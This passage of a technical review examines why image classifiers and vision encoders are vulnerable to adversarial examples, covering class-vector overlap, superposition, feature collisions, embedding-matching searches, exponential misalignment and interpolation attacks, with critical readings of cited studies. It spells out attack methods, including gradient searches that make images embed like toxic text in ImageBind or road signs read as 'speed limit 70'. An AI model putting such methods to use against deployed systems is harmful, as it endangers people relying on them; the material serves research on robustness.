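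Part of the correlation is built in, because each score is w_c · h. The actual and predicted pushes are both inner products with the same class vectors, so they agree whenever the attack moves h in roughly the direction w_t − w_s. A successful attack has to move h at least partly in that direction. In two dimensions, a random direction that meets this requirement has an average cosine of 0.64 with w_t − w_s, so a correlation of 0.89 is only moderate evidence that the attacks follow the class vectors. In 20 dimensions that average is about 0.18, so the 0.61 for CIFAR-100 is much stronger evidence.

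The values are also low at the loose end because, in a simplex arrangement, every other class has the same cosine with the target as with the source. All the r_c are then zero, so there is no pattern of side effects to predict.

### How much overlap remains when there is room

Stevinson and colleagues also report the average absolute cosine between two class vectors, but they do not compare it with the simplex arrangement. In a simplex of K classes, every cosine has absolute value 1/(K − 1). For random directions in m dimensions, the average absolute cosine is roughly √(2/(πm)).

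| Vision transformer | Measured average | Simplex | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 dimensions | 0.61 | does not fit | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 dimensions | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 dimensions | 0.16 | does not fit | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 dimensions | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

At the tight bottlenecks, the overlap is about the same as for any ten directions in a plane, or any 100 in 20 dimensions. With ten dimensions, the CIFAR-10 classes have almost exactly the overlap of a simplex, so little class structure seems to remain. These overlaps are averages, though, so a few pairs of classes could still be close together.

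In CIFAR-100, by contrast, the class vectors overlap about six times as much as they would in a simplex, although 100 dimensions leave room for one. This overlap is closer to that of random directions. Yet the same classes tend to be neighbours in networks with different starting points, whose cosine tables had a correlation of 0.92, so the arrangement is not random. Koromilas and colleagues found a similar difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

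The classes that training places close together mostly look alike, such as cat and dog. None of these experiments measured how often two unrelated classes, such as mushroom and reef, overlap. The truck attack does not need such a pair, because its side effects on horse and ship come from the arrangement of all the classes.

### Effective dimension

A network can also use far fewer dimensions than it has. The vision transformers have 384 dimensions without the bottleneck, but their representations may vary mainly along a few directions. Stevinson and colleagues measured this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. They counted how many of these directions are needed to account for 95% of the variance. This count is the effective dimension.

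In networks trained on CIFAR-10 without a bottleneck, the effective dimension fell from 29 to 6 as weight decay increased. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79, much as it had with narrower bottlenecks.

| Weight decay | Effective dimension | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
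| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

A network that appears to have plenty of dimensions could therefore still run short of them. Crowding doesn't explain all of this fall, though. Ten classes in a simplex arrangement occupy nine dimensions, so neural collapse alone would bring the effective dimension down to nine. Only the last two rows have too few effective dimensions for a simplex, and reaching those values took 15 and 20 times the weight decay that the researchers used in their other image experiments.

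Stevinson and colleagues conclude that ordinary regularisation may make networks easier to attack. The table supports a narrower claim, because it shows the pattern of successful attacks, not how many succeed.

### Whether less overlap makes a network safer

Widening the bottleneck made almost no difference to how hard the CIFAR-10 vision transformers were to attack. It should have made them harder to attack if overlap between class vectors were their main weakness. The attacks in this table move each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255.

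| Dimensions | Average overlap | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

To address the objection that a narrow bottleneck might simply produce a worse and more fragile network, Stevinson and colleagues tested the same networks on images with blur, noise and simulated weather. Accuracy on those images fell from 77.2% to 50.2% as the bottleneck narrowed, in step with accuracy on normal images. Accuracy under attack stayed low throughout, so adversarial vulnerability evidently differs from general fragility.

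The same figures fit the theory poorly, because the networks remained about as easy to fool even though overlap fell by four fifths. The attack succeeded on about 80% of the images that the two-dimensional network had classified correctly, and on about 85% of those that the ten-dimensional network had. Overlap between class vectors seems to affect which other scores an attack changes but to have little effect on whether it succeeds. Interference between features in earlier layers could still matter, but these experiments do not measure it.

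Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and superposition may be the main weakness only in networks short of capacity. Most of their evidence comes from small networks with a bottleneck that ordinary classifiers don't have.

Another experiment shows how much the arrangement of classes depends on the network's training. The researchers took a vision transformer trained on about 14 million images and trained it further on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck. It classified nearly every image correctly, and its class vectors were about equally spaced, in an order that varied randomly between runs. Once a network no longer confuses cats with dogs, apparently nothing in its training favours placing them side by side, so in a tight bottleneck a cat could just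 as well end up beside a truck. Unrelated neighbours may therefore be more common in a strong network with too few dimensions than in a weak one.

### Changing superposition directly

Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks of the type that Elhage and colleagues introduced, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. To control superposition, they varied how often each feature was active, from every input to one in ten. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. When they built attacks from the known overlaps, vulnerability correlated with the number of features per dimension at about 0.99.

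In one clear exception, vulnerability dropped for a while when the features formed opposite pairs, like those that would give ResNet-18 room for all its classes. Each feature then interferes with only one other, and ReLU can remove the resulting negative value. So a network's vulnerability depends on how its features are arranged as well as how many there are per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect using adversarial training, in which a network learns from both attacked and normal inputs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as adversarially trained ones. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar reduction, but they needed attacks 80% as large as the input to remove superposition completely.

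Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs, which complicates the comparison between networks. Gorton and Lewis think this would understate the effect of superposition rather than exaggerate it, because an attacker has fewer active outputs to use when features are rarer. The resistant networks provide a partial check, because adversarial training changed superposition without changing how often features occurred.

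Nobody knows the true features of a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the internal states of ResNet-18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The more resistant the network was to attack, the more accurately a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct its states from a fixed number of active features. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and they could think of no other explanation. Shi and colleagues object that other differences between the networks could affect reconstruction and that nobody has tested for them.

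A second result fits the theory better. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, as one would expect if an attack pushes many features at once. A simpler, single-step attack raised it only to 128.

### A contrary result

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* and found that it often fails. They too used sparse autoencoders, but counted features instead of measuring reconstruction. Each feature gets a share p_i of the total activity, and the effective number of features is

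F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

F is 100 if 100 features are equally active, and much lower if a few of them account for most of the activity. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer estimates the amount of superposition. In toy networks with known features, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount.

The effect of adversarial training depended on how hard the task was for the network. The number of features as much as doubled on simple two-class problems but fell by up to 60% on ten-class problems. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the later layers gained up to four times as many. That growth disappeared in a network a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes resistant to attacks by adding features, while one without it has to lose some.

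The growth in the later layers is hardest to reconcile with Gorton and Lewis, who found signs of less superposition in the same type of network, though with ImageNet photographs. The two studies measure different things, and either measure could mislead. A sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several, which inflates the count, and its results depend on its settings. Bereska and colleagues recommend using their count only for comparisons. More features also need not mean more harmful interference, given how much the arrangement of features mattered in the toy networks.

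Shi and colleagues reviewed all three studies and concluded that overlapping directions can cause vulnerability in controlled examples, but that nobody has established how common this is in ordinary deep networks. They also point out that the most convincing toy experiment removed superposition by adding dimensions, so it did not compare overlapping and non-overlapping features in networks of the same width. Such a comparison looks feasible for class vectors, because Koromilas and colleagues' training method brings the classes close to a simplex without changing the network's size. One could attack networks trained with and without this method and see which are easier to fool.

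## How images that look unrelated can share a representation

Attacks on a class's score depend on the class vectors, but an attacker can also target the representation h directly, without using the class vectors. For example, the attacker can alter a photograph of a mushroom until the network computes nearly the same h for it as for a photograph of a garbage truck. The two images are then an embedding match, meaning that they look different to people but have nearly the same representation. The last layer receives only h, so it gives both images nearly the same score for every class.

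### Feature adversaries and feature collisions

Sabour, Cao and colleagues introduced such images as "feature adversaries" in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016). They took a source image and a guide image, and searched near the source for an image whose representation was as close as possible to the guide's. No colour value could change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the result showed little or no visible trace of the guide.

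One experiment used 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs. In each pair, one image (the source) was altered so that its representation in CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, matched that of the other (the guide). CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's label, although the search for alterations did not use labels. Other networks gave the guide's label in 97 to 100% of cases.

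The altered images were hard to distinguish from ordinary ones by their representations. Depending on the network, 71 to 91% of them had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as the guide. However, the altered images were specific to one network. Other networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

Three years later, in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, Li, Zhang and Malik studied the opposite problem of how much an image can change without affecting the network. They traced this insensitivity to ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a layer computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − 5). The input (1, 2) gives 3 and 0, as do (−4, 7) and every other point where x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₁ is at most 5. Later layers receive the same numbers for all these inputs, so they can't recover the difference.

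In general, if a layer has d inputs and p of its outputs are positive, with p smaller than d, the inputs that produce exactly those outputs form a region of at least d − p dimensions. More training data can change the size of these regions but generally can't remove them.

Li and colleagues found approximate regions of this kind in VGG-16. In one test, they altered a photograph of a church to match a cleaver, using only patches of other photographs. They then mixed the resulting images at random 2,000 times. The network labelled every mixture "cleaver", with an average confidence of 80%.

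### How the search works

*Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* uses a simple version of the search. Let f(x) be the representation of image x, x₀ the starting image and x_t the target. The search looks for a change Δx that minimises

L = ½ ‖f(x₀ + Δx) − f(x_t)‖².

Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇L = Jᵀ (f(x₀ + Δx) − f(x_t)),

where J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in h changes as each colour value changes. At every step, the search moves the pixels a little in the direction that lowers L. It typically needed 3,000 to 25,000 steps, depending on their size, and the changes to the image remained too small to notice.

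### Insensitive and sensitive directions

Much of that work uses ImageBind, a model from Meta built on a version of CLIP. It turns 150,528 colour values into 1,024 numbers, so J has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. For small changes,

f(x₀ + Δx) ≈ f(x₀) + J Δx.

J has 1,024 rows, so h can respond to at most 1,024 independent directions of change in the input. In at least 149,504 other independent directions, more than 99% of the total, a small change has almost no effect on h. These directions span the null space of J.

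Singular value decomposition ranks the other directions by strength. Each has a singular value s_i, the factor by which a small step in that direction moves h. If a match requires h to move by amounts t_i along the corresponding directions, the smallest change to the image has length

√( Σ (t_i / s_i)² ),

so large singular values make small changes sufficient. In ImageBind, a few directions dominate.

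A three-pixel example shows how sensitive and insensitive directions combine. Let h = (50x₁, x₂), which is very sensitive to the first pixel and ignores the third. Image A is (0.50, 0.5, 0.1) and image B is (0.52, 0.5, 0.9), so they differ mostly in the third pixel. Raising A's first pixel by 0.02 gives both images the same h, (26, 0.5), but they still look different because their third pixels are 0.8 apart.

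The same contrast appears in ImageBind. Along the directions the search found, h changed about 100 times as fast as along random directions and about 10,000 times as fast as along directions in the null space.

Any encoder with fewer outputs than inputs has a null space. This is not a defect in itself, because a good encoder should ignore film grain or a slight change in lighting. The counting argument doesn't show that the ignored changes matter to people. Stronger evidence of a fault is the encoder's sensitivity to changes that people can't see, which move h all the way to another object's representation.

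### Tests on vision transformers

In the same study, the researchers matched images in ImageBind, three sizes of CLIP and five other vision transformers (BEiT, DeiT, Swin, ViTMAE and ViTMSN), using photographs from three datasets. The search worked on every image they tried. For example, altered photographs of flamingos received the labels heron, hummingbird, goldfish, jellyfish and mushroom. The researchers do not report how many pairs they tested.

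In a follow-up paper, *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) altered images so that their embeddings matched those of 992 short toxic comments, and ImageBind assigned the intended text every time. The image quality figures correspond to a typical change of only 1 or 2 steps out of 255 per colour value. In another demonstration, altered photographs of a stop sign, a bridge and a tunnel were all classified as "speed limit 70".

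*Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (Shams, Islam and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on medical images and added a strict limit on the change to each pixel. It counted a match as successful if the network gave the altered image the target's correct label.

| Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Successful matches | Average cosine with target | Average cosine with original |
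|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs, five grades | 81.3% | 73.9–76.4% | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Eye photographs, healthy or diseased | 87.2% | 73.0–74.0% | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Blood cells | 91.1% | 85.5% | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Skin lesions | 74.3% | 73.5% | 0.87 | 0.28 |

Even a perfect match fails this test when the network mislabels the target itself, so the first column is roughly the highest success rate to expect. Shams and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to such errors and say the representations matched closely in every case, but the cosines suggest otherwise. The average of 0.77 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees, and the dataset with the lowest cosine also has the largest gap between the first two columns. Many of these images evidently moved most of the way to the target without reaching it, which was usually enough to change the label.

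Published matching tests on newer general-purpose encoders, such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, are hard to find. The search needs only a gradient and more inputs than outputs, so there is no obvious reason it would fail on these encoders. However, it is unknown how much the search would have to change an image.

### Exponential misalignment

The Jacobian describes the surroundings of one image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ask a broader question: of all possible images, which ones does a network confidently assign to a class? They define this set as

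{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where p(c | x) is the probability of class c for image x. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so for CLIP they instead require a cosine of at least 0.6 between the image and a text such as "a photo of a bedroom". This is a demanding threshold, since real photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with a text that describes them and random noise reaches about 0.25.

To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise and change it step by step to raise the probability of the class, stopping once it passes the threshold. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ_j of the samples along their principal directions:

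d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j².

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10. If they vary in only two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, d is 100/82, or about 1.2, because one direction accounts for 90% of the variance.

The second method estimates dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal in a space of many dimensions. It underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

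| Network | Colour values | Participation ratio, photographs of a class | Participation ratio, network's set | Neighbour method, photographs | Neighbour method, network's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 3,060 | 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-sized images | 150,528 | 20 | over 135,000 | 45 | at least 3,450 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | 20 | over 130,000 | – | – |

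The samples looked like noise to people. The set for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks assign exponentially more images to each class than people would. They call this exponential misalignment.

### Why every image would lie near every class

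To connect dimension to attacks, Salvatore and colleagues model the set for a class as an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a D-dimensional cube of possible images. Take a random image and a random centre for the ellipsoid. In each direction, the squared difference between them averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, so those differences count in full. In the other d directions, only the part beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts. The expected squared distance is therefore about

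(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the typical radius. The first term shrinks to zero as d approaches D. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the squared distance drops from about 500 to about 50.

This model supports the general trend but does not explain invisible attacks. A squared distance of 50, spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, changes each value by about 32 steps out of 255, while the usual attack limit for these images is 8.

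The set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% probability comes close to nearly every image, but it doesn't fill nearly all of the space. Two classes can't both have a probability above 90% for the same image, so the sets don't overlap, and ten classes can't each take up most of the volume. Suppose a network assigned an image to one class whenever its first pixel was above 0.9, and to another whenever its second pixel was. Each set would extend in every direction, and changing one or two pixels would move any image from one class to the other.

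### Testing the prediction on robust networks

If this account is right, networks that resist attacks should have sets with fewer dimensions, and random images should lie further from those sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to more than 70%.

Both held. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 in the standard network to about 250 in the most robust ones. The squared distance from random noise to the set was close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

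The samples also became more recognisable, but only where the dimension was lowest. A network with 71% accuracy under attack produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from sets with participation ratios of 80 to 140. A network with 43% accuracy under attack produced only noise, and its lowest participation ratio was 1,397.

The measurements of distance and dimension are less independent than they appear, because every sample begins as random noise. If a small change is enough to reach the class, the samples are still almost pure noise and have nearly the same participation ratio as noise. A million images of pure noise would give an estimate of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 131,000 at ImageNet size, almost exactly matching the estimates for the standard networks. The high dimension may therefore be largely a result of the short distance, not its cause.

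In the strict mathematical sense, these sets have full dimension in every network, robust or not, because an image with a probability of 91% stays above 90% after a tiny change in any direction. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread, which can differ between networks.

Comparing the sets with photographs also somewhat overstates the gap between networks and people, because people recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures as well. The 18 networks differ in many ways, so the experiment can't show that lowering the dimension by some other method would make a network robust. The most secure finding is that, in a standard network, a small change can move an arbitrary image into an arbitrary class.

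### Far-apart classes

Two images can have the same embedding h, and so get the same scores, even if the vectors for their classes point in opposite directions. The matching loss doesn't include any class vectors, so the angles between them don't affect the search.

Sabour and colleagues' tests on random pairs are good evidence that this works in practice. Most pairs of ImageNet classes are unrelated, and their vectors are typically almost at right angles, yet nearly all the altered images took the guide's label. Closeness between classes might still reduce the change an attack needs, but these tests did not measure that.

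### Matches among ordinary photographs

Images from unrelated classes that share a representation come from a deliberate search. The network's accuracy limits how often ordinary photographs can match in this way. Two photographs with the same representation h get the same label, so if they show different classes, at least one label is wrong. ResNet-50 put only 2.3% of its test images in the wrong broad group, so photographs of animals can't often share a representation with photographs of objects.

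Ordinary photographs can have nearly matching representations, but the best-known pairs look much more alike than a mushroom and a truck. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) tested CLIP on "CLIP-blind pairs", which are images that CLIP represents as similar despite visible differences, such as the direction something faces, the number of objects or the viewpoint. One version of CLIP scored 12.6% on the test, and training it to agree better with DINOv2 raised this only to 15.6%.

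Which images lie close together also depends on the encoder. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) searched a large image collection for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in CLIP but below 0.5 in DINO, and for the reverse. CLIP grouped images that showed the same kind of object or contained the same written words, even when their styles differed, while DINO put more weight on visual similarity.

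Some images share exactly the same representation because they become identical before the network processes them. Models that answer questions about pictures often shrink them first, and *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) constructs visibly different images that become identical when shrunk. For example, if the software averages each block of pixels, a fine black-and-white pattern and a plain grey patch can produce the same result. No change to the network's representation could separate these images, because shrinking has already removed the differences between them.

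Shams and colleagues also observed that the matched images found by the search were much more sensitive to random noise than the originals. They propose detecting such images by adding noise, classifying the image again and flagging it if the label changes. This sensitivity suggests that the altered images occupy small regions near the original photograph, which random changes rarely hit but a gradient-based search can find.

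### What robust training changes

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran the matching search on standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50s. With a standard network, they could match a target's representation while the image still looked like the source. With an adversarially trained network, they could not get close until they allowed changes much larger than those used in training. When they removed the limit on changes, the image came to look like the target. At least in these examples, matching h in the adversarially trained network largely required matching the target's appearance.

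Later work shows that the improvement is incomplete. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments from 2023 by Feather and colleagues, who synthesised images to match the activity that a photograph produces at a chosen layer, then asked people to name what the images showed. For deep layers of standard networks, people did little better than guessing among 16 categories. Adversarial training made the images more recognisable than anything else the researchers tried, but still not fully recognisable.

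Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, changed images as much as possible while keeping the score of one class nearly constant. When they measured the change in pixels, people recognised the images from a robust ResNet-50 more easily than those from a standard one, but much of that advantage disappeared when the change was measured in the network's deep layers.

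Part of the remaining mismatch is peculiar to each network. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, searched for images whose representations matched a photograph's in several networks at once. For late layers, matching a single network gave unrecognisable images, whereas matching a group of convolutional networks gave recognisable ones, even when the networks had not been adversarially trained. Groups of standard transformers gave unrecognisable images, and groups of robust transformers gave natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified.

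## What happens on the line between two classes

A search for an embedding match changes a photograph as little as possible, whereas interpolation moves it steadily towards a second photograph. If a network correctly labels photographs of a mushroom and a coral reef, its label must change somewhere between them, and an attacker wants that to happen while a person still sees a mushroom.

### Three ways to mix two images

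Linear interpolation replaces a start point and an end point with the weighted average

(1 − t) · start + t · end,

where t goes from 0 to 1. The points can be pixels, representations or the codes of an image generator, and the halfway point looks different in each case.

Mixing pixels produces a double exposure. At t = 0.5, the mushroom and the reef are both visible at half strength, so the result is easy to tell apart from an ordinary photograph.

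Mixing two representations produces a list of numbers. To get an image from it, one has to search for an image with that representation or train a network to generate images from representations, as Balmaseda, Lin and Yang (2026) did in *From Pixels, Without Pre-training*. The resulting image depends on the search or the generator as well as on the mixed representation.

A generator's latent space lies between these two cases. Every code in it decodes to an image, and a good generator makes most of those images look realistic. The code halfway between a cat's and a dog's may decode to an animal with features of both, or to a cat or a dog.

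A straight line in one of these spaces is usually curved in the others. The calculations below are exact for the representation, but they don't show what happens when someone mixes pixels.

### How far it is to the boundary

Suppose that two class vectors w_a and w_b have length 1, that the angle between them is θ and that there are no biases. Start at h = w_a. The score for class a is 1 and the score for class b is cos θ. The distance between the two vectors is

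‖w_a − w_b‖ = √(2 − 2 cos θ) = 2 sin(θ/2).

The distance to the boundary is the gap between the scores divided by this length:

(1 − cos θ) / (2 sin(θ/2)) = 2 sin²(θ/2) / (2 sin(θ/2)) = sin(θ/2).

| Angle between the class vectors | Length of the whole line | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 77° (brain coral and jackfruit in GoogLeNet) | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.50 |
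| 20° | 0.35 | 0.17 |

The boundary is always halfway along the line. At h = (1 − t) w_a + t w_b, the gap between the scores is

z_a − z_b = (1 − 2t)(1 − cos θ),

which is zero at t = 0.5 whatever the angle. Placing two classes closer together shortens the path but does not change the fraction of it that an attacker has to travel. For the odd pair in GoogLeNet, the path is only about 12% shorter than for two classes at right angles.

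The line is the shortest route to the boundary because it runs in the direction w_b − w_a, which is perpendicular to the boundary. *On Designing Diffusion Autoencoders for Efficient Generation and Representation Learning* (2025) uses the same direction to move an image's code across a two-class boundary.

Photographs rarely have representations that coincide with a class vector, so for them the crossing can be anywhere on the line. Suppose that "mushroom" leads "reef" by g₀ in the first photograph and trails it by g₁ in the second. The gap changes at a constant rate between the two representations, so it reaches zero at

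t = g₀ / (g₀ + g₁).

If the starting image has a lead of 9 and the target image a lead of 1, the answer changes 90% of the way along the line, and if the leads are swapped, it changes after 10%. An attacker can therefore make the fraction small by choosing a target image with a very large lead. The distance to the change may not be shorter, though, because such a target may also be further away.

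### A third class on the way

The network might give neither answer in the middle of the line. Place three class vectors of length 1 in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, 0.87).

On the line from w₁ to w₃, the three scores are

z₁ = 1 − 1.5t, z₂ = 0.5, z₃ = −0.5 + 1.5t.

| Position t | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
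| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The network predicts the middle class from one third to two thirds of the way along the line. Because of this, an untargeted attack succeeds at one third instead of one half, but a targeted attack has to continue to two thirds.

This cannot happen in a simplex arrangement. Every pair of classes there has the same cosine, c = −1/(K − 1), so the score of any third class is

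(1 − t)c + tc = c

all along the line. The higher of the two end classes never scores less than (1 + c)/2, its value at the midpoint. Since c is less than 1, (1 + c)/2 is always greater than c, and the third class never wins.

For class vectors of length 1 in general, a third class m wins somewhere between a and b exactly when

cos(m, a) + cos(m, b) > 1 + cos(a, b).

If a and b are at right angles, m lies between them in this sense only if its average cosine with the two is above 0.5. In a network like GoogLeNet, 95% of pairs have a cosine below 0.1, so few classes are likely to lie between two unrelated class vectors.

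A third class can score highest much more easily between two photographs, because it only needs to be a strong second choice for both. Suppose the mushroom photograph scores 10 for mushroom, 2 for reef and 7 for sea anemone, while the reef photograph scores 2, 10 and 7. Halfway between their representations, the scores are 6, 6 and 7, so the network classifies that point as sea anemone.

### Double exposures that pass as photographs

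One might expect a model that could recognise unrealistic images to reject a double exposure. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, using models that estimate how probable an image is under each class. Such a model can assign an image to the class under which it is most probable, and reject it if its overall probability is too low.

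Rejection worked on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). The researchers mixed 1,487 pairs of digits from different classes, and the estimated probability dropped between the two originals. Every mixture passed as a real image on only 0.5% of the lines.

With CIFAR-10 photographs, every mixture on all 1,179 lines passed the threshold. On average, the model assigned slightly higher probability to the mixtures than to real photographs, and its output changed smoothly from one class to the other. The threshold rejected about 21% of real test photographs, so it was not especially lenient.

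To find out why, Fetaya and colleagues pasted digits onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but now rated mixtures as highly as the CIFAR-10 model had. They conclude that the cause is the amount of detail unrelated to the class. A model that scores the whole image gives the label very little weight, so an image halfway between two classes does not stand out.

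### A goose that looks like a terrier

An ordinary classifier can give the same label to every image along a line in pixel space. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues showed this in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023), using a method called level set traversal. A level set is the set of all images for which a network has the same confidence in a given class. The method starts from one image, such as a goose, and moves through images that the network confidently labels "goose" until it reaches one very close in pixel space to a photograph of something else.

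Each step has two parts. Let x be the current image, x_t the target and g the gradient of the loss for "goose", which is the direction in which confidence falls fastest. The method takes the difference Δ = x_t − x and removes the part that lies along g:

x ← x + η (Δ − ((g · Δ) / ‖g‖²) g).

Here η sets the step size. The remaining part of Δ is perpendicular to the gradient, so a small step along it barely changes the confidence. A larger step can still lower the confidence because level sets are curved. The method therefore adds a small change that raises confidence in "goose" again, and stops if the confidence falls too far below its starting value.

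For example, if the target lies 3 units to the right and 4 units up, and only upward movement affects the confidence, the step goes to the right. With only two colour values, the method would soon get stuck. An ImageNet-sized photograph has 150,528 colour values, so ruling out one direction leaves 150,527 others in which to approach the target.

As the goose image changed step by step into a Scottish terrier, a standard ResNet-50 kept classifying it as a goose with very high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues then measured the effect on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each paired with five random targets from other classes.

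The method's path from the original image to the final one can bend, but when the researchers tested mixtures of the two images along a straight line, confidence in the original class stayed high there too. They also tested triangles, each with the original image at one corner and two of the final images at the others.

| Network | Typical difference between final image and target, per colour value (out of 255) | Confidence in the original image | Average confidence on the straight lines | Share of the triangle at most 0.1 below the original confidence |
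|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 51% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 7 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 79% |
| DeiT-S, standard | 3 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 67% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 12 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 43% |

DeiT-S is a small vision transformer. The adversarially trained networks had learned to resist changes of up to 4 steps per colour value.

The straight lines stay inside the class even where much of the area between them lies outside it. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare the shape to a star, with an arm reaching from the goose towards any chosen image. If the line along an arm continues even slightly past the final image, confidence in "goose" collapses.

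For the standard ResNet-50, the final image is in effect a terrier photograph with an invisible adversarial change. On a line from the goose to the unaltered terrier, the network's answer must change before the end. If the terrier is altered by about 2 steps per colour value, the answer no longer changes before the end. Where the answer changes in pixel space can therefore depend on details that no one can see, and there is no counterpart to the halfway rule.

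Two images with the same label aren't always connected by such a line. The researchers also took 1,000 pairs, each made up of an ordinary photograph and an adversarial image that the network assigned to the same class. Along the straight line between the two images, the median confidence in that class fell almost to zero before rising again.

Adversarial training made the final images differ more from their targets, and in the transformer the images showed visible traces of the original. But in ResNet-50 it enlarged the region that the network confidently assigned to the original class, from 51% to 79% of the triangle. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to changes that people would notice. The transformer supports this less clearly, because adversarial training reduced its share from 67% to 43%. The adversarially trained transformer's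 share was slightly higher than the standard one's only when they allowed confidence to drop by 0.3.

All of this worked with randomly chosen targets, so it does not depend on the two classes being close.

### Attacks that mix codes

Attacks based on a generator's latent space avoid double exposures. In an early example, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Tsipras, Turner and Mądry used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. They took a photograph of a frog and one of a horse, and searched for the latent code whose image came closest to each. Decoding mixtures of the two codes produced a smooth series from frog to horse, although neither end reproduced its photograph exactly.

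In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) attacked face recognition by interpolation. They used a generator to change one attribute of a face, such as hair colour, and then mixed the original with the edited version. The line therefore ran between two versions of the same face, not towards the person the attacker wanted to impersonate. Mixing the generator's internal feature maps, which allows a different proportion at every position, worked better than mixing the attribute itself, which gives the attacker only one number to adjust. The attack succeeded 67.7% of the time on a commercial face verification service, without sending it any trial images.

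Schneider and Apruzzese (2022), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks*, mixed the original image with one of the target class. They imagined a seller who wants both a pricing system and human buyers to value a product more highly, so the change could be visible as long as it looked natural.

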